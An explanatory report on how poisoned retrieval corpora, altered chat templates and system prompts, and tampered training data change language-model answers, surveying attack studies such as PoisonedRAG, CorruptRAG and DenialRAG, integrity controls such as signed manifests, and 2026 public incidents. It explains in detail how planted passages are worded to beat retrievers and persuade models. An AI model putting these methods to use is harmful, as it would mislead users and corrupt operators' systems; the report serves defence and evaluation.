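# Poisoned Retrieval Sources, Edited Prompts and Tampered Training Data: How They Change AI Behaviour and Which Integrity Controls Help

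## Which inputs outside a model's weights can an attacker change?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends partly on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model, and partly on the text it receives with each request. The user writes only a little of that text. The operator puts standing instructions before every conversation, a small program adds markers showing who wrote what, and a search step often supplies documents. Training also derives the weights from text, mostly web pages written by strangers. Poisoning means adding or altering text in a corpus so that a model using it, or trained on it, behaves as the attacker wants.

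The US standards institute NIST (2025) attributes many of these weaknesses to the fact that language models take in data and instructions through the same channel. It compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for a name. The operator's rules, the user's question and a stranger's web page all reach the model in one string, and the model can distinguish them only by what it learned in training.

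### One question through an assistant

Suppose an employee asks her company's AI assistant how much she may spend on a hotel, and the travel policy sets the limit at £150 a night. Her question is the shortest-lived input. She can word it as she likes, and someone who intercepts the request can reword it, but the change affects only that query or, at most, the rest of the conversation.

The system prompt, which holds the operator's instructions for every conversation, comes before her question. It might tell the model to answer only from company policy and to be brief. The operator's staff can edit it, and so can anyone who breaks into the place where they store it. An edit affects every user at once and lasts until somebody restores the old text.

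The chat template then turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads. It is a small program, usually written in a templating language called Jinja2, that runs on every request. According to *BadTemplate* (2026), the template normally comes with the model's tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units the model can process), and whoever controls the template can insert text into the system prompt without the user's knowledge. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a stranger can get that control. Developers of open models typically release full-precision weights, which other people compress for ordinary hardware and republish, often as GGUF, a format that packs weights and template into one file. In April 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face held over 1.8 million GGUF files, with 3,130 distinct templates among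 them. Anyone who repackages a model can change the template without changing the weights. The altered template is saved in the file, so it survives restarts and runs for as long as that copy is in use.

Next come the documents. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a system that fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model to answer from. The collection it fetches from, private or on the open web, is the retrieval corpus. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, the work that set the pattern for attacks on such systems, break the process into two steps. An encoder first turns each passage, and the question, into a list of numbers, arranged so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The retriever scores every passage for similarity to the question and returns the top few. The model then writes an answer with those passages in front of it. Tran,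 Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, put the whole thing in one line:

y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

Here q is the question, D the corpus, R the retriever, P the instruction prompt, F the model and y the answer. An attacker can change q, D and P without modifying R or F. The notation has no symbol for the chat template, which determines how the pieces are combined into one string.

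Who can write to D depends on what the operator put in it. Zou and colleagues list people who edit Wikipedia, people who publish fake news or run their own websites, and insiders with access to a company's private files. Insiders would matter most in the hotel example. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that planted text persists across queries and sessions. Every employee who asks about hotels may get the altered page until someone cleans the corpus and rebuilds the search index from it. If an assistant keeps a memory of earlier sessions, a record planted there can also affect its later actions. An assistant that searches the live web has no corpus of its own to clean, so its operator has to block the page or wait for it to disappear.

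### A web page on its way into the weights

The other route, through training data, is slower and harder to reverse. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, gives unusually full counts of the web documents kept at each stage of preparing the training data. The developers started with 104 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, with a cutoff at the end of 2024, and extracted the text of 252.6 billion documents. Filters then removed addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages of unsuitable length, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. After the developers sorted these by topic and quality, about 3.15 billion web documents, roughly one in eighty of those at the start, contributed to the training mix and made up 76% of its text.

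None of these steps checks whether a page is true, so a fluent false page of normal length passes the same filters as an accurate one. The blocklists filter by origin, but crudely. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a pipeline that blocks known malicious domains, which does not block domains that nobody has yet reported. When several documents are nearly identical, the Olmo 3 developers keep the most recently crawled. If someone changes a single figure on a page between two crawls and both copies land in the same group of near-duplicates, the altered copy is kept.

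A web page's owner, or any editor on a site such as Wikipedia, can change the text until it is collected. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows that the contents of some datasets can be changed even later, because their publishers distribute only a list of web addresses and each user downloads the contents afterwards. Whoever owns an address at the time of download chooses what the user gets (split-view poisoning). Other publishers distribute a fixed copy, which retains a malicious edit made just before the copying even if moderators reverse it minutes later.

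Correcting the page or the dataset after training does not change the model. The text's influence is spread through the weights and lasts for the life of the model. NIST divides the methods for removing it into exact ones, which retrain from scratch or from an earlier saved state, and approximate ones, which update the weights and offer weaker assurance. Later training does not reliably remove a planted behaviour either. NIST cites cases in which backdoors (behaviours that appear only when a chosen trigger is present) persisted through both further fine-tuning and safety training.

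### False evidence, hidden instructions and poisoned examples

Planted text can affect a model in different ways. One is false evidence, a passage that looks like any other source but states something untrue. If a forged travel policy sets the hotel limit at £750 and the assistant answers £750, the model has done what the operator asked but relied on a false source.

Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in retrieved text that direct the model towards some task other than the user's question. NIST stresses that a third party carries out this attack and that the user is often the victim. Zou and colleagues regard injected instructions as less stealthy than false evidence, citing earlier work in which detectors found them with few false alarms. Such detectors would find no command in a false hotel limit.

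Poisoned training examples change the model's weights, so the attacker's text doesn't have to be in the assistant's input when the employee asks her question. In NIST's terms, this attack requires control over some of the training data, while indirect prompt injection requires control over a resource the model takes in at run time. Some attacks involve both the weights and run-time input, such as the backdoors Tran and colleagues include in which a retrieved document carries the trigger for a behaviour that someone trained into the model earlier.

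### Checking one altered figure

If someone changes the travel policy's £150 to £750, the company can detect the edit by comparing content hashes. A content hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any byte of the file changes. The company records the hash when it approves the page, then recomputes it whenever the assistant loads the page. The common SHA-256 function produces 64 characters whatever the size of the file, and even this one-digit edit would produce a hash that looks unrelated to the old one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different page with the same SHA-256 hash.

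Training pipelines already compute such hashes, though usually for another purpose. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes using SHA-256 to find and remove exact copies, which reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. Matching hashes show that two pages are the same, but not whether either is the page its author wrote.

A hash manifest lists approved files with their content hashes, so it can reveal a file nobody approved, which a single hash cannot. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis on an assistant for UK building rules, registered the official documents in a manifest and tested a filter that excluded unlisted documents without assessing their content.

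A Merkle tree does the same job more efficiently for large collections. To build one for eight policy documents, a program hashes each document, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. The altered figure changes the travel policy's hash, the two hashes above it and the root. Someone with a trusted copy of the root can check the travel policy using only three other hashes from the tree, or about twenty if the collection has a million documents. Comparing the old and new trees from the top down also finds the altered document.

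These hash checks fail if the attacker can rewrite the stored hashes along with the page. A digital signature guards against this by showing cryptographically that the holder of a given key approved exactly this content. The finance office signs the manifest or the root with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. An attacker who recomputes every hash still cannot sign the result without the private key. A signed snapshot is a fixed copy of a whole dataset or corpus, hashed and signed by its publisher. The table assumes that the assistant checks content before loading it and rejects whatever fails.

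| Check | Figure altered after approval | Figure altered, stored hashes rewritten | Forged second page added | Figure already wrong at approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash stored beside the page | Detects | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Unsigned manifest | Detects | Misses | Detects | Misses |
| Signed manifest or signed Merkle root | Detects | Detects | Detects | Misses |

A provenance record instead shows where the £750 came from. RAND's *Data Provenance* uses IBM's definition, a historical record of data's origins as it moves through various processes. For the travel policy, it would list the author, each edit, the account behind it and the approval. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends a signed log to which entries can only be added, with every revision signed by the person who made it. Such a record may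 not stop the edit, but it helps an investigator find the culprit and whatever else came from the same account. It also supplies the information needed for a provenance filter, a rule that admits or ranks documents by where they came from.

The last column of the table applies however strong the cryptography is. Integrity means that the content is unchanged since someone approved it, not that it is true or was safe when approved. If the finance office mistyped the figure, or an attacker altered the draft the day before it was signed, the page passes every check. So does an approved document with instructions hidden in it. The NSA guidance says that signed metadata does not on its own establish whether content is true. Its formal definition of data integrity also covers how far data can be trusted because of its origin and history, but a hash can only test whether the content has changed.

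Some inputs have no approved version to compare against. NSA notes that crawled web data has no original curated version to which anyone could attach a hash. A repackaged model file can present a similar problem. If the developer never published a compressed version, there is no official hash for the whole file to match, and someone would have to compare the template separately. Defence research has also mostly focused elsewhere. Xu and colleagues classified 64 works mainly about attacks and 56 mainly about defences, up to April 2026. Of the attacks, 42 begin by planting content before retrieval, but only four of the defences start from the integrity, provenance or repair of the corpus.

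### Judging a defence

Attack success rate is the share of attacked queries on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Clean accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly when nothing has been poisoned, and refusal rate is the share of questions the system declines to answer. A low attack success rate means little without the other two, because an assistant that refuses everything scores zero. In He's experiments, every version of the defence that ended by checking the answer against its cited sources met the target for attack success, but did so by refusing 69 to 80% of poisoned queries. Clean accuracy fell by up to 74 points. A defence can also lower clean accuracy without refusing, for example by discarding the documents that held the right answer. Some attacks that Xu and colleagues describe aim to make the system refuse, and in those cases extra refusals are themselves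 the harm.

Studies also differ in what they count as a successful attack. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) counts an attack as successful if the answer contains the attacker's text, and an answer as accurate if it contains the correct text. If an assistant replied that one page gives £750 but the official limit is £150, its answer would count as both a successful attack and an accurate answer. A study by He counts an attack as successful only if the attacker's value appears, the correct one does not and the system has not refused.

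The choice of scoring method can reverse the ranking of defences. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested adapted versions of two published defences, TrustRAG and KeywordAgg, on the same 100 questions with one planted passage each. By text matching, the attacker's answer appeared 46 times under TrustRAG and 42 times under KeywordAgg, so KeywordAgg looked slightly better. When a second model judged whether each reply endorsed the attacker's answer, the counts were 7 for TrustRAG and 20 for KeywordAgg. TrustRAG's replies often mentioned the planted claim to question it.

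Dahal and Xiong recommend recording four answers to every question, one for each combination of with or without poison and with or without the defence. This reveals wrong answers that the defence itself causes, which a count of blocked attacks misses. Few studies do this. Xu and colleagues warn that headline rates from different papers cannot be ranked because the attackers, budgets and scoring differ. A comparison of defences within one experiment is therefore better evidence than a lower rate from another paper.

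## How do a few planted passages change a retrieval system's answer?

An attacker who wants the company's assistant to quote a £750 hotel limit has to get a passage past two stages. The retriever must return the passage among the top k texts for the employee's question. The model must then take its answer from that passage and not from the genuine policy beside it. Zou and colleagues call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition, and derive both from one optimisation problem. In the earlier notation, y = F(q, R(q, D), P), the attacker looks for the set of planted passages Γ that maximises

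(1/M) × Σᵢ 1[ F(qᵢ, R(qᵢ, D ∪ Γ), P) = tᵢ ]

M is the number of questions the attacker targets, tᵢ is the answer the attacker wants for question i, and D ∪ Γ is the corpus with the planted passages added. The bracket equals 1 when the system gives the wanted answer and 0 otherwise, so the expression is the attack success rate. The attacker may add N passages per question, and N was five in most of the experiments.

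An outsider who can neither read the corpus nor query the model cannot solve this problem directly, so Zou and colleagues handle the two conditions separately. Each planted text has one part that makes it resemble the question and another that supports the false answer. A language model writes the second part, and the attacker checks that a model shown only that part gives the false answer. This took between one and three attempts on average.

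PoisonedRAG tested its attack with two levels of knowledge about the retriever. In the black-box setting, the attacker knows nothing about the retriever and words the passage like the question so that the two will be rated as similar. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when an operator uses a published one, and can tune the wording to raise the similarity score. The extra knowledge made little difference. With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, the black-box attack succeeded on 97%, 99% and 91% of questions in three standard question sets, and the white-box attack on 97%, 94% and 90%.

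Almost all of this research uses the same question sets. Natural Questions draws on 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, HotpotQA on 5.2 million Wikipedia passages, and MS-MARCO on 8.8 million web passages. Zou and colleagues took 100 questions from each set, planted five passages per question and had the retriever return five passages for each question. The black-box attack succeeded 88% to 99% of the time across eight models.

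Their comparison of partial attacks shows why an attacker needs both conditions. These are the results for Natural Questions in the black-box setting:

| What the attacker planted | Share of the top five that was planted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only the part resembling the question | 100% | 3% |
| Only the part supporting the false answer | 48% | 69% |
| Both parts together | 96% | 97% |

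On HotpotQA, the false part alone succeeded every time because it resembled the question closely enough for the retriever to return it. A plausible false article on the right subject can therefore sometimes work without being tailored to the retriever.

### Why a larger corpus gives little protection

The proportion of planted passages hardly matters, even if it is five among millions, because the model receives only the five highest-scoring passages. A planted passage reaches the model whenever fewer than five others score higher.

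Suppose the assistant's corpus holds a million passages, and the five closest to the hotel question score 0.82, 0.79, 0.77, 0.74 and 0.71. A planted passage needs only to beat 0.71 to enter the top five. Someone who writes it for this question may well reach 0.90, higher than the genuine policy, which also has to cover trains, meals and taxis. Now suppose the company makes the corpus ten times larger, and the nine million new passages include three good ones on hotel costs, scoring 0.86, 0.84 and 0.80.

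| Corpus | Planted passages | Scores of the top five (planted ones in bold) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | None | 0.82, 0.79, 0.77, 0.74, 0.71 |
| 1 million | One | **0.90**, 0.82, 0.79, 0.77, 0.74 |
| 10 million | One | **0.90**, 0.86, 0.84, 0.82, 0.80 |
| 10 million | Five | **0.91, 0.90, 0.89, 0.88, 0.87** |

Nine million extra passages raised the score a planted passage had to beat from 0.71 to 0.79. A larger collection protects against the attack only through the few added texts that closely match the question, and an attacker who targets that question can usually outscore those too. Consistent with this, when Zou and colleagues repeated their attack on a Wikipedia collection of 21 million passages, the black-box version succeeded 95%, 100% and 94% of the time on the three sets of questions.

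Retrieving more passages helps somewhat more than adding passages to the database, because it puts genuine passages next to the planted ones. With five planted passages among 50 retrieved ones, the black-box attack on HotpotQA still succeeded 41% of the time. The operator also pays for the model to process ten times as much text.

The same narrow aim makes the poison hard to notice, because an operator who tests the assistant with ordinary questions would probably see nothing wrong. Zou and colleagues asked the poisoned system 1,000 other questions. It retrieved the black-box passages for 0.3% of them, and no answer changed. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) reports a similar test of a newer attack that plants one document per question. With 100 such documents in the corpus, none ranked in the top five for any of 100 unrelated questions.

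### From five passages to one

When an attacker plants five passages and the retriever returns five, the model often sees no honest source. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that this takes the attacker a lot of effort and is easier to detect. They also found that for most of 50 questions from Natural Questions, fewer than three of the top five passages retrieved by an unpoisoned system supported the correct answer, so five planted passages would outnumber them.

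Zou and colleagues tested their black-box attack on Natural Questions with different numbers of planted passages among the five retrieved. The attack succeeded on 48% of queries with one planted passage, 84% with three, and 100% with five. Later work shows that a single passage can do nearly as well as several if it is written differently, so an attack doesn't always need a majority of the passages.

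Zhang and colleagues' CorruptRAG attack uses only one planted passage per question. The attacker must know the correct answer, which anyone with access to the assistant can find out by asking it. The passage presents that answer as out of date and the attacker's answer as current. One version of the attack uses a fixed template. In the other, a language model rewrites the template as ordinary prose, so that the passage can also change the answers to related questions that the template would not affect.

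In tests on 100 questions from each of the three sets, with GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo, the two versions of CorruptRAG had success rates of 84% to 98%. PoisonedRAG, limited to one passage, managed 48% to 83%. Almost all the improvement came from the generation condition, because the retriever returned the single passage at least 97% of the time for both attacks. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini, for example, the PoisonedRAG passage reached the model in 99% of cases and succeeded in 69%, while the templated CorruptRAG passage reached it in 98% and succeeded in 97%.

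A year later, *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) extended this approach. Earlier attackers often avoided mentioning the correct answer, presumably because doing so might make the model more likely to give it. A DenialRAG passage, at most 100 words long, names the correct answer, rejects it and gives a reason why other sources might be mistaken. The attacker again knows the question and the correct answer but has no access to the retriever, the model or the rest of the corpus.

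The test covered eight models and used 100 questions from each of the same three question sets. Success ranged from 31% for GPT-5.5 on MS-MARCO to 94% for the small open model Mistral-7B on HotpotQA. Zhurekbay and colleagues also ran four other one-document attacks on the same questions. The table gives average success over the three sets and splits the models into a cheaper group (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini) and a group the researchers call frontier models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-flash).

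| Attack, one document each | How the document supports the false answer | Cheaper models | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | States it | 54.7% | 42.8% |
| AuthChain | Cites invented experts or institutions | 73.9% | 49.3% |
| Direct injection | Instructs the model to give it | 77.8% | 57.8% |
| CorruptRAG, prose version | Presents it as an update | 76.5% | 64.7% |
| DenialRAG | Names the correct answer and rejects it | 83.5% | 53.2% |

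Every attack succeeded less often against the frontier group, but DenialRAG's success rate fell by 30 points and CorruptRAG's by only 12. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can check a flat contradiction against what it learned in training, but can't use that training to tell whether a fact has changed since. The results for GPT-5.5 fit this explanation well. CorruptRAG succeeded against it on 76%, 91% and 69% of questions in the three sets, compared with 44%, 44% and 31% for DenialRAG.

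However, newer models were not consistently safer. DenialRAG's average success rate was 52% against GPT-4o, 69% against the later GPT-5.2 and 40% against GPT-5.5. Direct instructions, the crudest method in the table, succeeded on 91% to 99% of questions with GPT-5.2. Operators therefore cannot infer a model's resistance to one attack from its release date or its resistance to another.

### Why one passage can outweigh several honest ones

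Planted passages work partly because often few of the genuine passages retrieved contain the answer. The top five for the hotel question might include the travel policy, a page on meal allowances, an old announcement and two pages on booking trains. Only the travel policy states the limit, so a forged page that gives £750 competes with only one page rather than four. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern for most questions, even in a clean corpus.

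The honest page also doesn't rebut the forgery, because its author wrote it before the forgery existed and had no reason to defend the £150 figure. If the forged page describes £150 as last year's limit, the two pages no longer appear to conflict, since one seems to give the old figure and the other the new one. A careful human reader with only these pages might also conclude that the forged figure is current. Retrieval exists partly to supply facts newer than the model's training, so a model that always preferred its own memory would be of little use for company policy, and it would have no memory of a private document anyway.

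Zhurekbay and colleagues tested this account on four of the models by removing or changing parts of the passage. Removing the denial lowered average success by 17.1 points, more than any other change. Using a denial that did not name the correct answer lowered it by about 9 points, and moving the denial to the end lowered it by about 12. A shortened passage with a single sentence of denial did nearly as well as the full one on two of the three question sets. Denying the correct answer matters more than the amount of supporting detail.

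Adding honest passages around the planted one did little to reduce the attack's success. On Natural Questions, success against Mistral-7B was 87% with the planted passage alone and 93% with 19 clean passages added. Against Llama-3.1-8B, it went from 86% to 83%. The planted passage's position in the context also made almost no difference. These tests always gave the model the planted passage, so they concern only the generation condition, and both models are small. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply count sources.

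Dahal and Xiong reached a similar conclusion by removing passages from successful attacks. They planted five PoisonedRAG passages per question, then retested each successful attack with only one planted passage left in at a time. In 91 of 92 successes on Natural Questions, and all 96 on HotpotQA, at least one passage produced the attacker's answer on its own. Extra passages make success more likely, perhaps because one is more persuasive than the rest, but an attack rarely depends on their combined effect.

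### How success depends on the corpus, the retriever and the model

The experiments above use corpora of general knowledge and a retriever that compares meanings. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) varies both and uses a more elaborate attack, which plants two documents, a "sleeper" and a "trigger". The sleeper deals mostly with legitimate topics but contains phrases that make it more similar to the trigger. The trigger carries the harmful content, such as instructions for getting around a login system. An automated search replaces words in both documents to raise their similarity to the target question.

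Thornton's success criteria differ from those of the other studies. Co-retrieval means both documents reach the top results for the target question. Stealth means they appear for fewer than 30% of harmless test questions. Overall success requires both, but doesn't measure what a model then writes. Thornton used 67,941 posts from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site for security specialists, and 96,561 Wikipedia articles from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset.

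| Search method | Corpus | Attacks | Co-retrieval | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector, top 10 | Security Stack Exchange | 9 | 44% | 11% |
| Vector, top 10 | FEVER | 9 | 100% | 0% |
| Vector, top 5 | Security Stack Exchange | 50 | 38% | 6% |
| Hybrid, top 5 | Security Stack Exchange | 50 | 0% | 0% |
| Vector and hybrid | FEVER, 2,000-document sample | 25 | 100% | 0% |
| Hybrid, attack redesigned for it | Security Stack Exchange, 2,000-document sample | 25 | 100% | 20–44% |

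The 0% for FEVER reflects a failure of stealth. The retriever returned the planted documents every time, but Wikipedia has little text about security, so they came up for almost any question that touched on it. The score is not evidence of safety, because an attacker who did not mind being noticed would have faced no obstacle. On Security Stack Exchange, the planted documents blended in better but had more competition from other documents.

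The result that matters most for operators concerns hybrid retrieval, which adds a keyword score to the usual vector similarity. BM25, an older method, scores a passage by how many of the question's words it contains, with more weight on rare words. A hybrid retriever rescales both scores to lie between 0 and 1 and mixes them:

score = α × vector score + (1 − α) × BM25 score

With α = 0.7, an honest passage with a vector score of 0.80 and a keyword score of 0.90 gets 0.56 + 0.27 = 0.83. A planted passage that the attacker tuned only for meaning might have a perfect vector score of 1.00 but a keyword score of 0.20, which gives 0.70 + 0.06 = 0.76. It would rank above the honest passage under vector search but below it under hybrid search. In Thornton's test, co-retrieval fell from 19 of 50 attacks to none at α = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The attack also failed in all 25 variations that added keywords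 to the planted documents by simple rules.

Thornton then redesigned the search to raise both scores together. In the example, a planted passage that scored 1.00 on each scale would get a combined score of 1.00 and rank first. Co-retrieval against hybrid search rose to 25 out of 25 at every setting, and overall success was 20% at α = 0.7, 36% at 0.5 and 44% at 0.3.

The paper concludes that hybrid retrieval still makes attacks considerably harder, but it compares the redesigned attack's overall success rate (20–44%) with the original attack's co-retrieval rate (38%). On either measure, the attacker who knew about the hybrid retriever did better against it than the original attacker did against plain vector search. Co-retrieval was 100% compared with 38%, and overall success was 20–44% compared with 6%. Some of that difference may come from the smaller corpus, since 2,000 documents give the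 planted passages far less competition than 67,941. Thornton also recommends an α of 0.5 or less, but the original attack scored zero at all three settings and the redesigned one was least successful at 0.7.

Hybrid retrieval probably stops documents tuned only for vector similarity, and many operators already use it because it finds better results. The evidence that it stops the other attacks described here is weaker. Thornton did not test PoisonedRAG's black-box passages, which contain the wording of the target question and so should also get a high keyword score.

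To test what happens after retrieval, Thornton gave five models the planted pair together with five harmless documents, in 15 scenarios. The models' answers contained usable attack instructions in 7 scenarios for GPT-5.3, 8 for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, 9 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 for Llama 4. A separate judgement of harmfulness ranked the models differently, with harmful answers in 1 scenario for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 5 for GPT-5.3, 13 for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and 14 for Llama 4. The sleeper document alone never led to harmful output. These rates assume that retrieval has succeeded. If the 38% co-retrieval rate applied to the same scenarios, the chance that a model would retrieve the pair and then give usable attack instructions would be roughly 18% to 35%.

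All the samples are small. Zero successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, and 19 in 50 with a rate anywhere from 26% to 52%. Attack success on GPT-5.3 and GPT-4o differed by only one scenario, and GPT-5.3 ran with a setting that makes its output more random. In a final test on 156,777 documents from a security company, documents written for another corpus failed in all three scenarios, but documents tuned with the company's own encoder ranked first or second in each. This suggests that knowing the target system matters a great deal, but three scenarios are too few to measure how much.

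### How far the rates carry over to working systems

The chance that an attack works in practice is the product of three probabilities: that the planted text gets into the corpus, that the retriever then returns it, and that the model then adopts it. All these experiments begin with the text already in the corpus, which sets the first probability to 1. That assumption is reasonable for an insider who can edit the company wiki or for anyone who can publish a page that the system indexes. For a corpus that only a few people can write to, the published success rates show how often an attack would work after a break-in, but not how likely the break-in is.

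The test systems are also simpler than many real ones. Operators commonly split long documents into chunks before indexing them and add a reranker, a second model that reads the question with each retrieved passage and reorders the list. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions with GPT-4o and found that its success rate fell from 88% without these steps to 13% with them. Chunking can separate the part of a planted text that resembles the question from the part that carries the false answer, and a reranker scores passages higher when they make sense on their own. *Confundo* (2026) argues that earlier attacks worked on datasets whose documents were too short for chunking to matter. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) found that a reranker trained only on harmless data made existing targeted attacks largely ineffective.

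This protection works only against attackers who ignore it. Nie and colleagues built an attack that accounts for chunking and reranking, and it succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 13% for PoisonedRAG. The attacker needed a publicly available reranker of the same general type as the target's, but not the target's own. When the researchers designed the attack without a reranker, its success rate fell to 56%. Their comparison did not include CorruptRAG or DenialRAG, so it is unclear how well those attacks work against a reranker.

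In tests on more complex systems, the attack succeeded less often, but still on more than half of the questions. Zou and colleagues tried PoisonedRAG on some of these systems, although *Architecture Matters* (2026) describes the evaluation as limited to the standard sequence of retrieving and then answering. Two designs that assess the retrieved passages before using them reduced black-box success to between 73% and 87%. Against an agent that searches repeatedly and reasons between searches, the attack succeeded on 72%, 58% and 52% of questions in the three sets. The agent may have fared better because it can ask follow-up questions that the attacker did not plan for.

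In most of these studies, the attacker knows the target question word for word, but real users phrase things in their own way. When Zou and colleagues planted the passages and then had GPT-4 reword the questions, black-box success fell only from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO, so the attacker needs to know the topic but not the exact wording. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) varies the attacker's knowledge by revealing only some of the query's terms. It notes that two known terms reveal much more of a short query than of a long one. An insider could guess most of the wording of a common question, such as one about the hotel limit, but probably not that of an unusual question about a particular customer's contract.

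Success rates also depend on the choice of questions. The benchmark questions have short factual answers, and few resemble a request to summarise a policy or weigh two options. Selection within a benchmark may also matter a lot. Zhang and colleagues report that the prose version of CorruptRAG succeeded on 85% to 89% of questions with GPT-4o. Zhurekbay and colleagues ran the same attack on the same model and datasets, also with one planted passage and five passages retrieved, and got 36% to 57%. They kept only questions that the clean system answered correctly, which removes cases where the model had no firm answer. This may account for part of the gap, along with differences in the retriever and the generated passages. Any single figure from this literature is therefore uncertain by tens of percentage points.

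Scoring is another source of uncertainty because most of these studies rely on text matching. Zou and colleagues checked the scores by hand for five models and found small differences. For GPT-4 on Natural Questions, the black-box attack success rate was 97% by text matching and 92% by hand. Text matching counted one reply as a success even though GPT-4 had attributed the false answer to an alternate universe and then given the correct one.

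The scoring rule makes a large difference with one planted passage but little with five, because five seldom leave an honest source for the model to mention. Dahal and Xiong planted a single PoisonedRAG passage per question and used Llama-3-8B with no defence. By text matching, the attack succeeded on 60 of 100 HotpotQA questions and 64 of 100 from Natural Questions. When a second model judged whether the replies endorsed the attacker's answer, the counts were 35 and 42. The judge was unsure about some replies, including 9 of those on HotpotQA, so the true figures may be somewhat higher. The attacker's answer also appeared in 17 of the 100 HotpotQA replies before anything was planted, sometimes because the question offered it as one of two options.

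The CorruptRAG and DenialRAG passages contain both the correct answer and the false one, so a cautious model may mention both and reject the false one. Neither study reports how often text matching counted such a reply as a successful attack. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring adoption of the false answer separately from correctness, across 1,911 replies, and by including a control with no corrupted passages.

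## Has this happened to chatbots and AI search in public use?

Yes, during 2026 a journalist, a group of hoaxers and several fraud operations put false text on the open web, and AI products with millions of users repeated it. How often this happens is far less certain, because most public cases are documented by only a handful of AI answers, and the larger tests count bad links without establishing that anyone planted them for an AI system to find.

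### Tests with invented facts

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain got ChatGPT and Google's AI to tell people he was a champion hot-dog eater, as he describes in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*. He explains in a Scientific American interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that he had received a tip that changing these tools' answers could be as easy as publishing an article on one's own website. He wrote one on his personal site, which gets little traffic, ranking technology journalists by their results in an invented South Dakota contest. He says the work took 20 minutes.

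Google's data showed no search interest in the subject, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, so Germain's page had practically no competition, which made the test easier. A false claim about a bank's phone number would have to compete with the bank's own pages. Germain also did not report a success rate over repeated questions.

Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* describes a test in which false accounts competed with a brand's official information. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, invented a brand called Xarumei, built it a website and asked several AI products about events that had never happened, such as a product defect. Before the false accounts were published, two versions of ChatGPT answered 53 or 54 of 56 questions correctly, while Perplexity failed about 40% of them, partly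 because it confused the brand with the phone maker Xiaomi. Ahrefs then published the false accounts on other sites, and five products gave details from one of them, an article on the blogging site Medium, over those in the brand's official FAQ. The official page had little more standing than the false one, though, because the brand lacked the customers, press coverage and history that an established company would have.

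The digital marketing agency Fractl reported an even higher figure in a test covered by ConsumerAffairs (2026). Models recommended a fictional company in up to 100% of runs, though that is the highest result, not the average. Fractl also found that about half of the recommended brands changed when it asked the same question twice, so a single screenshot is weak evidence of what the next user will see.

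### Short comments on pages that agents keep finding

The most careful measurement comes from Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) at Cornell Tech, in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. They studied agents that break a question into many web searches and then write a report with citations. They gave three open-source agents (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink) 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a broadband contract or choosing antivirus software.

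Pages that ordinary users can write on, mostly Reddit threads, made up 17% to 23% of the web addresses the agents retrieved. The same pages kept appearing, and OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 different product-comparison questions. An attacker can therefore comment on a page that comes up for most questions about the topic, without having to predict the user's wording or the agent's searches.

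The researchers simulated such comments without posting anything. They intercepted the agents' real search results and added about 13 words promoting a fictional product or business to the search engine's short extract from a chosen page, but only if the search had returned that page. In one run, Co-STORM recommended a nonexistent Mexican restaurant in Austin and cited a real Reddit thread as its source.

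| Agent | Runs in which search returned the planted text | Reports naming the fictional entity, among those runs | Reports naming it, among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The 38–51% rate in the paper's abstract, shown in the third column, covers only runs in which the search engine returned the altered page. An attacker who cannot control the search engine would get the results in the last column, 22–37%. In a harder version, the planted text sat at the end of full Reddit threads and made up at most 4% of what the agents retrieved. The fictional entity still appeared in 18–31% of all reports, although this version altered three pages per topic instead of one.

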